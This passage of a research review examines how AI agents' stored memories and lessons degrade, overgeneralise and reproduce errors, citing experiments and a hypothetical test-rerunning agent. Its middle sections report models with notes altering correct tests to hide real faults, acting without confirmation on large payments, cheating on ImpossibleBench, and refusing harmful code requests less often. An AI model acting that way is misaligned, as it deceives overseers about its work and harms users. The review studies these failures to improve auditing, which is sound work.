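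In another failure, which the paper calls interference, a lesson loses the conditions under which it holds. One of ALFWorld's six types of chore involves examining an object under a lamp. After the 200 rewrites, the notes contained the instruction "Always illuminate targets with the desklamp during planning and fetching", and 21 of the 38 entries opened with some version of it. The lamp is a distraction in the other five types of chore. The notes had also lost an accurate tip from the twentieth rewrite, that the agent can cool or clean an object while holding it.

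Overfitting is the opposite mistake, where an entry keeps details it should have left out. One entry for chores that involve heating something and putting it away gives the usual last step as "put/place mug in cabinet", but the object isn't always a mug, and the destination can be a shelf or a countertop. In the puzzles, lessons drawn from a narrow run of examples still worked on exact repeats but failed on small variations.

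Faulty lessons in memory can make a model fail a puzzle it would otherwise solve. After 250 puzzles covering all six selection rules, one memory held only lessons about keeping the most common shape. In a paired run, GPT-5.4 then attempted a puzzle that required keeping the largest object. It got all ten test grids right without the memory and two of ten with it. Both programs it wrote did the same thing to the selected objects, but the one written with the memory selected them by shape instead of size.

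A model can also turn its mistakes into advice. In one run, GPT-5.4 could see its failed attempts as well as its successes, which the researchers hoped would help it remove bad entries. Instead, it mistook a line of code that recurred in the failed programs for a deliberate technique, and two of its five final lessons described that technique. Even an agent with a correct grader can therefore reflect on its own error and endorse it.

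An entry's count of past support can hide changes in its wording. ExpeL, a memory system that learns rules from experience, adds a vote to an entry when the model agrees with it and also when the model edits it. Its top entry began as specific advice about examining one object with another and had 28 votes in that form. Successive edits turned it into general planning advice and finally into a near-tautology about preferring actions that advance the current goal. By then it had 99 votes, about 80 of which were for earlier versions, by the paper's estimate. An auditor can treat such a count as evidence only if the log shows which wording each vote was for.

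### Keeping the episodes

The researchers tested which part of the rewriting causes the damage by restricting what the model could do as it consolidated the puzzles one at a time.

| What the consolidating model could do | Accuracy at step 400 |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons in place | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add or delete lessons, with the old ones in view | 64.0% |
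| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw episodes and write no lessons | 76.6% |

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* concludes that rewriting in place is the most damaging step, but the table doesn't really support that. Forbidding in-place rewriting gained 6.8 points, and hiding the old lessons as well gained another 20. In this setting, reading old lessons while writing new ones seems to have done more harm than editing the old ones. An error could then pass from an old lesson to new ones even in a store that never changes existing entries. The evidence for this is thin, because the three middle rows have no measure of variation between runs, and hiding the old lessons stopped helping when there were eight puzzles per update.

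The result in the last row is better supported. With raw episodes in memory, the score averaged 76.6% over ten runs, twice the no-memory score, and did not decline along the stream. In four repeats on ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 51.6% of chores with no memory and 91.1% with a log of every past episode. Three published systems that consolidated the same material scored between 57.1% and 75.3%. The logs held a summary of each episode, so this result is stronger evidence that merging episodes hurts performance than that shortening them does.

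Raw episodes didn't always outperform consolidated lessons. On AppWorld, a consolidation system called ACE scored 74% with Claude Haiku 4.5, while no set of logs scored above 70%. According to the abstract, agents free to keep raw episodes were twice as accurate as agents forced to consolidate, but the ten-run averages for those two modes are much closer. The agents with free choice ended about six points ahead when each update covered one puzzle and eight points behind when each covered eight.

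If the deployment agent kept its episodes, it would preserve some details that the lesson leaves out, such as which tests failed and how often. But this wouldn't correct the episodes wrongly recorded as successes. The puzzles avoided that problem because they had known solutions.

### One conversation can be enough

A lesson can become too broad without hundreds of rewrites. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in pairs of sessions. In the first session, the model handles a harmless task and writes a note about it. (Some experiments repeat this step over several sessions.) In the second, it starts afresh on a task to which the earlier experience doesn't apply. The researchers give it the note, a transcript of the earlier work, or no memory at all. The right behaviour is the same in all three conditions, so any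 extra failures come from the memory.

One experiment begins with a small clean-up, such as deleting a to-do file. The model asks for confirmation, and the user replies with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The later task has much higher stakes. In one version, the model has to notice that a payment run of about $1.2 million would go to an unverified account, and ask before proceeding.

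The second experiment closely resembles the deployment agent's situation. A test fails because it is out of date, while the code is correct and read-only, so the right fix is to update the test. After ten repairs of this kind, the model meets a case where the test is correct and the code is broken, such as a permission check that gives an unknown role administrator rights. The model should leave the test failing and report the problem. The researchers counted how often it changed the test so that the fault no longer showed.

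| Model | Acted without asking: no memory | With transcript | With note | Hid the fault: no memory | With transcript | With note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 33% | 81% | 11% | 45% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 11% | 49% | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6% | 9% | 38% | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 14% | 15% | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 2% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

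The first three columns of results cover coding tasks, and the rates for everyday tasks were similar. GPT-5.6 hid the fault in 36% of cases without memory and 96% with its notes. Fable 5's low figure includes the 39% of sessions with notes that its safety filter ended. Excluding those sessions, it hid the fault in about 9% of cases.

In 79% of the altered tests, the model kept the same check but replaced the expected answer with the faulty one. If someone later repaired the code, the test would fail. The old lesson would apply to that failure too, and an agent that followed it might undo the repair or change another test to match. Wrong lessons could plausibly become entrenched this way, though Liang and colleagues didn't run the experiment that far.

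Each rate for hidden faults rests on only six sequences of notes per model. Opus 4.8 hid 8% of faults after five repairs, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen, so the wording of a few notes probably matters a great deal. The large differences between having a note and not having one are convincing, but the exact percentages and the ranking of the models are much less so.

Two further experiments tested how models give feedback. Some users described a painful event and asked for kindness. With notes from those conversations, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem in 55% of comparisons, up from 21%, and missed 29% of errors in the user's mathematics, up from 22%. Other users complained that people had reassured them instead of correcting them. Notes from those conversations led Opus 4.7 to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

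Liang and colleagues also used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so that a model can pass only by cheating. With notes from the ten test repairs, Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, while Sonnet 4.6's rose by four points. The researchers take this as a sign that stronger Sonnet and Opus models are more susceptible. The evidence for that trend is weaker than it looks, because they counted every run that hit the message limit as honest. Among the runs that finished, Opus 4.7's rate rose only from 88% to 95%, while Fable 5's, which had barely changed on the main measure, rose from 22% to 34%. Opus 4.8's increase was still large, from 60% to 95%.

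### Too broad when written, too broad when read

A model can overgeneralise when it writes a lesson, storing a rule that covers more situations than the experience justifies. For example, it turns the instruction "go ahead, no need to check with me", given during a clean-up, into a note never to ask for confirmation. A model acting as judge rated 93% of 599 notes about permissions as broader than the instructions they were based on.

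A model can also overgeneralise when it reads a lesson, by acting on it in situations the text doesn't cover. Tests that give the model only the transcript separate this effect from overgeneralising when writing the lesson, because a transcript contains the full original conversation and no broadened wording. Sonnet 4.6 still acted without asking in 33% of coding tasks in these tests, so better note-writing would remove at most part of the problem for that model.

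Narrow wording gives little protection. Notes that the judge rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. Only 15% of GPT-5.6's permission notes contained a standing rule, against 69% to 94% for the Claude models, yet its notes also raised its rate of unsafe actions. A reviewer therefore can't assume that the agent will observe the limits written into a lesson.

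These figures don't measure how often this happens in daily work. The researchers chose every later task to lie outside the scope of the earlier one, and they loaded the note automatically, whereas a real agent might never retrieve it. They also stopped after measuring the later task and didn't feed its result back into the memory, so the experiments show how a wrong lesson starts but not whether repeated use reinforces it.

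### Why the missing part is usually a condition

Liang and colleagues reduce the problem to a small example. Suppose that acting at once is right in one context, c₀, and harmful in every other. A note can keep the context or drop it:

m_full = (act, c₀)  m_gist = (act, ·)

An agent that follows m_full exactly never acts harmfully. An agent that follows m_gist acts immediately in every situation, so its rate of harmful actions rises from zero to P(x ≠ c₀), the probability that a new situation x differs from the original situation c₀. If that probability is small, the lesson will appear correct for a long time.

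The deployment agent's figures fit this pattern if 85 of its 100 monthly test failures come from a slow network and 15 from the collision in the checkout code. The full lesson would be "rerun the test if the failure log shows a network timeout", and an agent following it would investigate all 15 collisions. The stored lesson is just "rerun the test", without the condition. A rerun passes in two out of three collisions, so the agent releases ten of the 15 faults, which accounts for the ten extra defects a month.

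Suppose the agent wrote the lesson from six episodes. The chance that all six were slow-network failures is 0.85⁶, or 38%. In that case, the lesson was accurate about everything the agent had seen. Every episode involved a timeout, so nothing showed that the timeout mattered more than other details the episodes shared, such as the name of the service. A model trying to write something short and reusable has good reason to leave out the timeout along with the rest. If one of the six was a collision, the rerun probably passed, and the episode counted as another success.

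Zhang also suggests that specific details are the most likely to drop out each time a model rewrites a summary, because they are its least predictable words. This would fit the desk lamp and the lost tip about cooling, but the experiments don't test it directly.

Neither paper measures what share of wrong lessons in real use are rules that have lost a condition, but there is good reason to expect such rules to make up most of the wrong lessons that last. The misgrouped puzzle entry describes something that never works, so anyone who follows it and checks the answer will see it fail. An overfitted entry about mugs and cabinets seldom applies. But a rule that has lost its condition still gives correct results on the cases that produced it and on most later ones.

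The deployment agent's lesson would therefore pass if it were replayed against the episodes it came from. Exposing the fault requires testing the lesson on a different kind of failure, ideally before the agent stores it, and judging the outcome by something other than whether the rerun passed.

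## Experiments on how wrong lessons spread and outlast deletion

An agent can follow a wrong lesson because it reads either the lesson itself or an episode recorded while the lesson was in use. Deleting the lesson leaves those episodes in place, so anyone cleaning up a memory store needs to know how readily agents copy their own past work.

### Copying a similar episode

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that store whole episodes without writing lessons from them. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one classifies attacks on networked devices. For each new task, the software retrieves one to four similar past tasks and shows the agent what it did in them. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model.

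The more closely the retrieved tasks resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled its old output, a pattern Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. Similar tasks often have similar right answers, so an agent that ignored its memory would show some of the same correlation. An intervention on the driving agent gives stronger evidence of copying. The researchers retrieved the same episodes but replaced the agent's recorded paths with correct ones, and performance improved immediately. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent stored everything or stored whatever a model grader had passed.

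The choice of what to store made a large difference to two of the three agents.

| What the agent added to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a fixed set of examples) | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every episode | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Episodes that a model graded as good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Episodes that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

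The hospital and driving agents did worse when they stored every episode than when they stored none. Having a model grade the episodes nearly doubled the hospital agent's accuracy but left the driving agent below its starting point. The best results depended on known answers, which a deployed agent seldom has.

Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting episodes that the agent had retrieved a minimum number of times if the tasks that used them had scored badly on average. When tasks were graded against known answers, this raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When the model did the grading, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. A grader that allows wrong episodes into memory is also unreliable for choosing which ones to delete. Nearly all of the deployment agent's rerun episodes are marked as successes, so this method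 would delete them last.

### Repeating whatever scored well

Agents also repeat behaviour that earned high scores in the past, even where it no longer serves the user. For *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 test cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gives the model a history of actions and feedback, followed by a new request. In one medical case, a person had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breaths. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5, chose the harmful action that had succeeded in the past, but none did so without the memory.

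The researchers wrote these histories by hand to make the bad habit tempting, so the figure measures how susceptible the models are, not how often this happens in practice. A prompt telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently cut the average failure rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

A lesson can also change behaviour on tasks unrelated to the work that produced it. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent distil strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs, then asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% before it had any memory to 54.4% afterwards, a drop that an audit testing only software repairs would have missed.

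Their longest experiment simulated 100 rounds of customer service with one model, Qwen2.5-72B, and tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. The share of unsafe answers stayed stable until round 60 and then jumped. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with good ratings.

If that explanation is right, one well-rated episode can start a bad habit, and an auditor can't rely on seeing a gradual decline first. But ten queries are too few to rule out a gradual start. An agent with a true unsafe rate of 10% would give ten safe answers in a row 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The explanation is also based on reading the logs. A better test would remove the refund episode, rerun the simulation, and see whether the jump still happened.

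### One error in a chain of eight steps

Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tests what happens when a memory keeps a wrong conclusion but drops the evidence behind it. At each step, the agent learns of one more purchase and adds it to a running total. The software compresses the exchange into a note of at most 200 characters, which is the agent's only record at the next step. Kwon plants a wrong subtotal at the first step. At the end, Kwon gives the agent a correction that identifies where the error is but not the right figure, and asks for the true total.

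One version of the note keeps the latest total, as an ordinary summary might, and the other keeps the list of purchases but drops the total. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and the second is for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Steps in the chain | Wrong steps, note keeps the total | Correction succeeds, note keeps the total | Correction succeeds, note keeps the purchases |
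|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 / 0.8 | 12% / 19% | 100% / 100% |
| 2 | 1.5 / 1.4 | 17% / 12% | 88% / 100% |
| 4 | 3.0 / 3.0 | 8% / 0% | 75% / 69% |
| 8 | 7.3 / 7.0 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

In a control without the planted error, no steps were wrong at any length, so passing notes from step to step didn't create errors by itself. A chain of sums nearly guarantees that the number of wrong steps will grow, because a running total that starts $10 too high will stay $10 too high unless something corrects it. Habits may not carry errors forward in the same way.

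Corrections failed when the agent hadn't kept the purchases, because it had nothing from which to recompute the total, and a stronger model couldn't make up for that. Keeping the purchases solved the problem until the list outgrew the 200 characters, as it did in every eight-step chain. The deployment agent's lesson has the same weakness. If an engineer told the agent that some of the test failures behind the lesson had been real, the agent couldn't work out from the lesson which ones.

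Kwon wrote the notes in these chains from a template, but in a separate experiment Llama 3.1 8B summarised sessions of about 25 turns. Each session contained an inconspicuous rule that determined a dollar amount. As the space for the summary shrank, the share of errors that another model could correct from it fell from 46% to zero. When the prompt asked Llama to keep whatever was needed to recompute the answer, the share stayed between 56% and 82%.

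A wrong note can also be worse than no note. On booking dialogues, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a wrong time in 49% of cases when its note contained a wrong time, and never when the note was blank. It marked these answers as unverified, but software that reads only the answer field would miss the warning. Sonnet 4.6 declined to answer in both conditions.

The agent's options also matter. In simulated customer service, GPT-5.4 passed every doubtful case to a human when it could. When it had to act without that option, it made the wrong exchange 79% of the time, compared with 4% for Opus 4.8.

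Planted errors are probably a harsh test. When Llama made its own arithmetic mistakes and then no longer had its working, it declined to answer in all ten cases that Kwon examined.

### From lesson to episode to new lesson

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an error can return after someone deletes the lesson that contained it. They call the process error reproduction and write the path as

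s_parent → e → H → s_candidate

The agent reads an old lesson, s_parent, while it works and produces an episode, e. Later, the agent writes a new lesson, s_candidate, from a set of records, H, that includes e. The model that writes the new lesson may never see the old one, but it can infer the same rule from what the agent did under the old lesson's influence. If someone deleted the deployment agent's lesson, the agent's records of apparently successful reruns would still suggest it.

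Wang and colleagues split the risk into three probabilities. Suppose an auditor has some way of flagging lessons as harmful. Let q be the chance that a round of consolidation uses at least one episode produced under a flagged lesson, α the chance that the new lesson is then flagged too, and η the chance that the system stores it. The chance that all three happen is

qαη

Suppose consolidation reads ten episodes drawn at random from a month's 1,000, and the agent produced 100 of the 1,000 under its rerun lesson. Then q, the chance of reading at least one of those 100, is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If α is 30% and η is 90% (values chosen only for illustration), each round has about an 18% chance of storing the habit again. Over ten independent rounds on the same month's episodes, the habit has about an 86% chance of returning at least once, even if someone deleted the original lesson before the first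 round.

This product follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it doesn't imply that errors will grow, but it does separate three possible repairs. A system can lower q by keeping affected episodes out of consolidation, α by writing better lessons, and η by vetting lessons before storing them.

### Ten rounds with different kinds of memory

Wang and colleagues compared memory designs on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld to see which records are worth keeping. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and updated its memory as it worked. After each round, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The table gives success rates after the tenth round, averaged over the three benchmarks.

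| Memory | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma 4 31B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 44.5% | 53.4% | 40.6% |
| Episodes only | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% | 53.5% |
| Lessons only | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Episodes and lessons | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% | 49.3% |
| Episodes, with lessons discarded after use | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 59.9% |

On average, every memory design outperformed having no memory. Adding stored lessons to episodes lowered Llama's score by about ten points and Qwen's by about five, but raised Gemma's by about two. Stored lessons were therefore not inherently harmful, and their effect depended on the model.

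Some of Llama's loss may have little to do with wrong lessons. With both kinds of memory, it averaged just over one model call per ScienceWorld task and succeeded on 7% of tasks. One call is rarely enough to get far into a task, and the experiment doesn't establish why Llama stopped so early.

The design in the last row is the paper's proposed remedy, which it calls anti-persistence. The agent keeps its episodes and their outcomes, and writes advice for one task at a time. It can read up to five similar episodes as they are, extract action patterns from successes, draw up a plan from successes, or derive warnings from failures. To choose among these options, the software looks at up to ten similar past tasks and scores each option as

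r̂ + c√(ln N / n)

Here r̂ is the option's average result on those tasks (weighted towards similar and recent ones, with a small deduction for extra model calls), N is the number of tasks consulted, and n is how many of them used the option. The second term favours options with little testing. With c at 0.5 and N at 10, an option tried twice gets a bonus of 0.54 and one tried four times gets 0.38. After the task, the software stores the episode and discards the advice. Writing fresh advice each time did not increase the total number of model calls, which was 9.3 per task, compared with 9.5 for episodes alone.

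The comparison with other designs doesn't isolate the effect of discarding advice, because only this design has the selector. A narrower experiment compared versions that used fresh advice and then either stored or discarded it.

| Model and benchmark | Advice discarded | Advice stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
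| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

This is the paper's best evidence that keeping lessons does harm, but it doesn't show that errors were reproduced. The harm may instead come from advice written for one task fitting the next one badly, which is the overgeneralising that Liang and colleagues found when models read old notes.

Screening lessons helped in one setting but not in another. When GPT-5.5 screened new lessons before storage, the success rate of a lessons-only memory on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. When the researchers added the screened lessons to the anti-persistence agent, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. They had no uncertainty estimates for either result.

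The 59.9% average also depends on well-chosen settings. The default value did best in every sensitivity test, sometimes by a wide margin. Raising the selector's discount factor from 0.998 to 1, so that it never discounts old results, lowered Qwen's score on ALFWorld from 96.0% to 88.7%. Qwen scored 84.4% with episodes alone.

A more serious limit for real deployments is that these benchmarks grade episodes correctly. If the deployment agent discarded its lesson after every task, it would write its next advice from episodes in which rerunning the test had apparently worked, so it would probably advise rerunning the test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that errors can still pass through stored episodes, and Xiong and colleagues give good reason to expect this.

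### What the provenance data can support

The paper offers some evidence that wrong lessons give rise to new ones. For each new lesson, the researchers identified its parents, the older lessons that were in the agent's context during the episodes the new lesson came from. They flagged a lesson if the test tasks that retrieved it had a success rate at least five percentage points below that of the tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama on ALFWorld.

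Error reproduction would produce this pattern, but so could harmless lessons. If the agent retrieves a harmless lesson mainly on hard tasks, the lesson is flagged because those tasks often fail. The agent will probably also retrieve new lessons written from the same episodes on hard tasks, and they will be flagged for the same reason.

The flags are also very noisy, since a lesson could qualify after only three retrievals. If an agent succeeds on half its tasks, a lesson that has no effect and is retrieved three times has a 50% chance of being flagged, because it would be flagged if at most one of those three tasks succeeded. The paper gives no group sizes, and the researchers hadn't checked the totals against the detailed logs. They describe the result only as an association, which seems right.

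A convincing test would start with two copies of a memory from which a wrong lesson had been deleted. Researchers would then remove the episodes produced under that lesson from one copy, and the same number of unrelated episodes from the other. If the lesson returned more often in the second copy, the episodes produced under it would be bringing it back. For now, error reproduction is a plausible mechanism with little direct evidence, though Yang and colleagues did see an agent write a new blank operation after reading one.

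### Agents that ignore their lessons

All of this assumes that agents act on their lessons. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by damaging agents' memories and checking whether performance changed. They emptied episodes, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with episodes from unrelated tasks. They also emptied lessons, altered key parts, or replaced them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols. The experiments covered four memory systems, including ExpeL, and nine benchmarks.

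Damaging the episodes usually lowered performance a lot, while damaging the lessons usually made little difference. This held for Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and for stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Lessons also received low weights in estimates of how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output.

To check whether the episodes were distracting the agent from the lessons, Zhao and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four sets of web tasks, but replacing them with symbols or irrelevant advice had almost no effect. Very little of the benefit therefore came from the lessons' content. In paired runs, taking a lesson out also changes the length and layout of the prompt, so a fair comparison may need neutral text in its place.

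An unchanged average can hide real effects. If a lesson helps an agent succeed at ten tasks but causes it to fail at ten others, the success rate stays the same. Zhao and colleagues found tasks on which an agent succeeded without lessons but failed with them. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures on shopping sites, lessons had distracted the agent from its goal in 45% of cases, led it to rely on wrong assumptions about the page in 32%, and led it to jump to conclusions in 23%. Chance variation between runs could account for some of these failures, but they make it unlikely that the agents ignored their lessons altogether.

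### Why the experiments disagree

The sharpest conflict is with the results of Liang and colleagues, whose notes made Sonnet 4.6 far more likely to act without permission. Models do vary in how much a bad memory affects them, but Zhao and colleagues also tested Sonnet 4.6, so a difference between models can't be the main explanation.

In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the short note affected Sonnet 4.6 more than the full transcript did, so the explanation also can't simply be that agents follow episodes and ignore lessons.

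The type of decision is a better explanation. An agent about to make a payment can easily ask first or go ahead, and it can use a note about permissions to choose. In a household simulation, the agent has to find the right sequence of commands. A past episode contains such a sequence, while a general tip about searching adds little. On questions a model can answer from its training, neither form of memory matters much. Qwen3-32B scored 62% on one set of 100 such questions with its memory intact, and between 63% and 65% under every kind of memory damage.

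The way researchers damage a lesson probably matters as well. An agent has good reason to disregard a string of symbols or advice about an unrelated task, but it might still follow a wrong instruction that is fluent and relevant. Wang and colleagues came closest to testing this. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of lessons for AppWorld with the same intended scope, one correct and one wrong, and Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks with each set. It succeeded on 40% with the correct lessons, 20% with the wrong ones and 23% with none. The content clearly mattered, but the agent completed only about one fewer task with the wrong lessons than with no lessons.

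No experiment has yet varied the decision, the model and the kind of damage one at a time, but so far the decision and the kind of damage seem to explain more of the disagreement than the model does.

### Where an auditor should look

Lessons deserve attention before general advice does when they settle a choice the agent could easily make either way, such as whether to ask for approval, investigate a warning, or ignore a failed check. "Rerun a failed test and continue if it passes" is one such lesson. A note that recommends careful planning may have little effect even if it is vague or wrong. Lessons that hold the only surviving version of a figure or finding also deserve early attention, because there may be no other source left to correct them from.

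For these lessons, the auditor should measure the behaviour directly, for example by counting how often the deployment agent reads the failure log before rerunning a test.

The search also has to include the episodes produced under a suspect lesson, because the agent can copy them if it retrieves past episodes while working or rereads them during consolidation. If an agent discards its lessons after use, an auditor has even less to read, so the operator would have to log those lessons somewhere the agent can't retrieve them.

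## Long simulations and reports from deployed agents

Few of the experiments so far followed an agent for more than a few hundred updates, and none covered months of real work. The deployment agent's lesson causes harm slowly, so a short test could easily miss it. Evidence over longer periods comes from simulations that give an agent a long artificial history and from the records of people who run agents in their own work.

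### How AgingBench works

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) presents AgingBench, a benchmark that measures how an agent's reliability changes as its history grows. A program generates conversations between a user and an assistant in six settings, such as academic research, a software project and a household budget, and inserts facts into them. In session 1, for example, the user mentions that their library membership number is 46912. Later sessions mention the membership numbers of an uncle and a cousin. The memory system receives the sessions in order, with nothing to mark which sentences matter. At ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50, the researchers freeze the memory and ask about the facts.

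The main results come from 50-session histories of about 122,000 tokens each, with 18 histories for most combinations of memory system and model. Only the experiments that increase one difficulty at a time, such as how often a fact changes, use 200-session histories.

In the main tests, each answer is a name or a number that a program checks against an answer key, so lenient grading can't inflate the scores. The questions also seem fair. A strong model that could read the whole history answered 99% correctly, and a model that checked each question flagged 3.7% as flawed.

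Zhu and colleagues divide degradation into four kinds.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Summarising or rewriting drops a fact | Share of facts missing from the store at session 50 |
| Interference | Similar items crowd out the right one | Fall in accuracy from session 8 to session 50 on facts still in the store |
| Revision | The agent gives an outdated value | Share of changed facts for which the agent names a version other than the current one |
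| Maintenance | A change to the system removes stored facts | Extra share of facts lost after a change of model, compared with a run that kept the old model |

### Locating the fault

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the agent failed to store the fact, failed to find it or misread it, so the researchers ask the same question under three conditions. In P1, the agent works normally. In P2, a perfect search tool finds the relevant items in the agent's own store. In P3, the agent receives the relevant passages from the original conversations, so its store and search don't affect the answer. In P2 and P3, it also receives competing items, such as the uncle's number, and has to distinguish them from the relevant ones.

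If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the accuracies under the three conditions, then

retrieval error = A₂ − A₁

writing error = A₃ − A₂

use error = 1 − A₃

Suppose an agent scores 60%, 85% and 98%. Of its 40 points of error, 25 come from retrieval, 13 from writing and 2 from use.

In one history, the user's budget app works with ZephyrBank, while Alex's app works with StarlingBank. When asked which bank the user's app works with, the agent answered StarlingBank with six of the seven memory systems. Perfect search corrected the answer for three of the six. With the other three, the agent needed the original conversation to answer correctly, because their stores no longer linked ZephyrBank to the user's app. One of those stores, Mem0's, contained the sentence "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" but didn't identify "it". The sentence was true of Alex's app but misleading without that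 detail, much like the deployment agent's lesson without its condition.

Zhu and colleagues use these error figures to identify the likely stage of failure, not as an exact causal breakdown. At session 50, the agent's use error was at most 3% when it received clean evidence, but reached 20% for Mem0 when the same evidence was mixed in with everything the agent would normally have read. A test that presents evidence on its own can therefore underestimate an agent's use error under normal conditions.

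### What the simulations found

The table covers five of the ten memory systems. Naive RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) keeps every exchange and searches for those closest to the question. The self-managed notebook lets the model add, rewrite and delete notes after each session. The Summarize system rewrites the whole memory after each session, and the Consolidating system keeps the latest session in full and folds older ones into a summary. MemoryOS sorts exchanges into topics and builds a profile of the user. In each pair, the first figure is for gpt-4o-mini, a small, old OpenAI model, and the second is for gpt-6-luna, a much newer one. Higher figures are worse.

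| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 0% / 0% | 37% / 37% | 57% / 54% | 0% / 0% |
| Self-managed notebook | 76% / 9% | 17% / 3% | 50% / 6% | −21% / 18% |
| Summarize | 88% / 56% | 15% / 21% | 56% / 13% | −3% / 24% |
| Consolidating | 88% / 97% | 16% / 17% | 19% / 4% | 7% / −1% |
| MemoryOS | 0% / 0% | 35% / 22% | 87% / 85% | 0% / 0% |

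Naive RAG lost no facts, but its accuracy with gpt-6-luna fell from 99% at session 8 to 62% at session 50 because similar items pushed the right one out of the search results. The newer model didn't help with this, because it can't use items the search doesn't return. With gpt-4o-mini, the agent rarely said it didn't know. Instead, it increasingly gave another person's value, which looks like any other answer in a log.

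The memory methods that rewrite their stored text lost the facts. Some of this loss comes from the benchmark's word limit, which allows Summarize and Consolidating only about 2% of the history's length. If a rewrite is still well over the limit after a second attempt, the software cuts off the end. In one case the researchers traced, a line about the user's favourite cosmetics brand moved from 40% of the way through the summary to 93%, then disappeared during a series of these cuts. A higher limit might have preserved the line.

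With gpt-6-luna, the notebook kept 91% of the facts. This need not conflict with the earlier finding that GPT-5.5 eventually did worse at puzzles with its self-managed notes than with no notes, because writing a good lesson requires deciding how far an experience generalises, while keeping a membership number only requires copying it. An agent could therefore score very well on AgingBench with the rerun lesson still in its notebook.

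The maintenance column shows what happened when a different model took over the memory at session 30. The notebook lost an extra 18% of its stored facts when gpt-4o-mini took over from gpt-6-luna, and kept an extra 21% when the change went the other way. But a newer model doesn't always maintain a memory better. A Consolidating memory lost an extra 64% when Claude Haiku 5.5 took over from Haiku 4.5. The results vary a lot between histories (the 24% for Summarize has a standard deviation of 50 points), but an auditor has good reason to recheck a memory after any change to the model that writes it.

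In another test on the 200-session histories, gpt-6-luna had to count how many times a fact had changed. Even with the whole history in view, it got the count right for 92% of facts that had 6 versions and only 6% of those that had 30. The test used just 12 histories, but the drop is too large to be chance. To decide whether to trust the lesson "rerun a failed test", an agent would similarly need to count how many reruns came before a reported defect. It seems unwise to let a model estimate that from its notes when ordinary software can keep a tally.

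The scores probably overstate how well the agents remember, because most questions name exactly what the agent has to recall. When the researchers instead asked for a task that depended on the fact, such as writing an email to "my current nutritionist", accuracy fell across the systems they tested. Most of the failed replies still looked complete. But the test is also harder than real use in one way, because each changing fact goes through 24 versions in 50 sessions.

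### What a test of wrong lessons would need

AgingBench plants facts that are true when the user states them, and the agent has nothing to infer. The assistant's side of the conversation is also written in advance, and the agent's answers at the checkpoints never enter its memory, so the agent can't reinforce its own errors.

To test whether an agent learns wrong lessons, researchers would have to plant episodes that could teach it one. They could generate 100 failed software tests, 85 from network timeouts and 15 from a real fault, and have the agent decide what to do about each. The agent would see only the immediate result, such as a passing rerun, and would store that result and its own actions in memory. The researchers would keep a separate record of which releases contained a defect. They would then test the agent separately on timeouts and on real faults.

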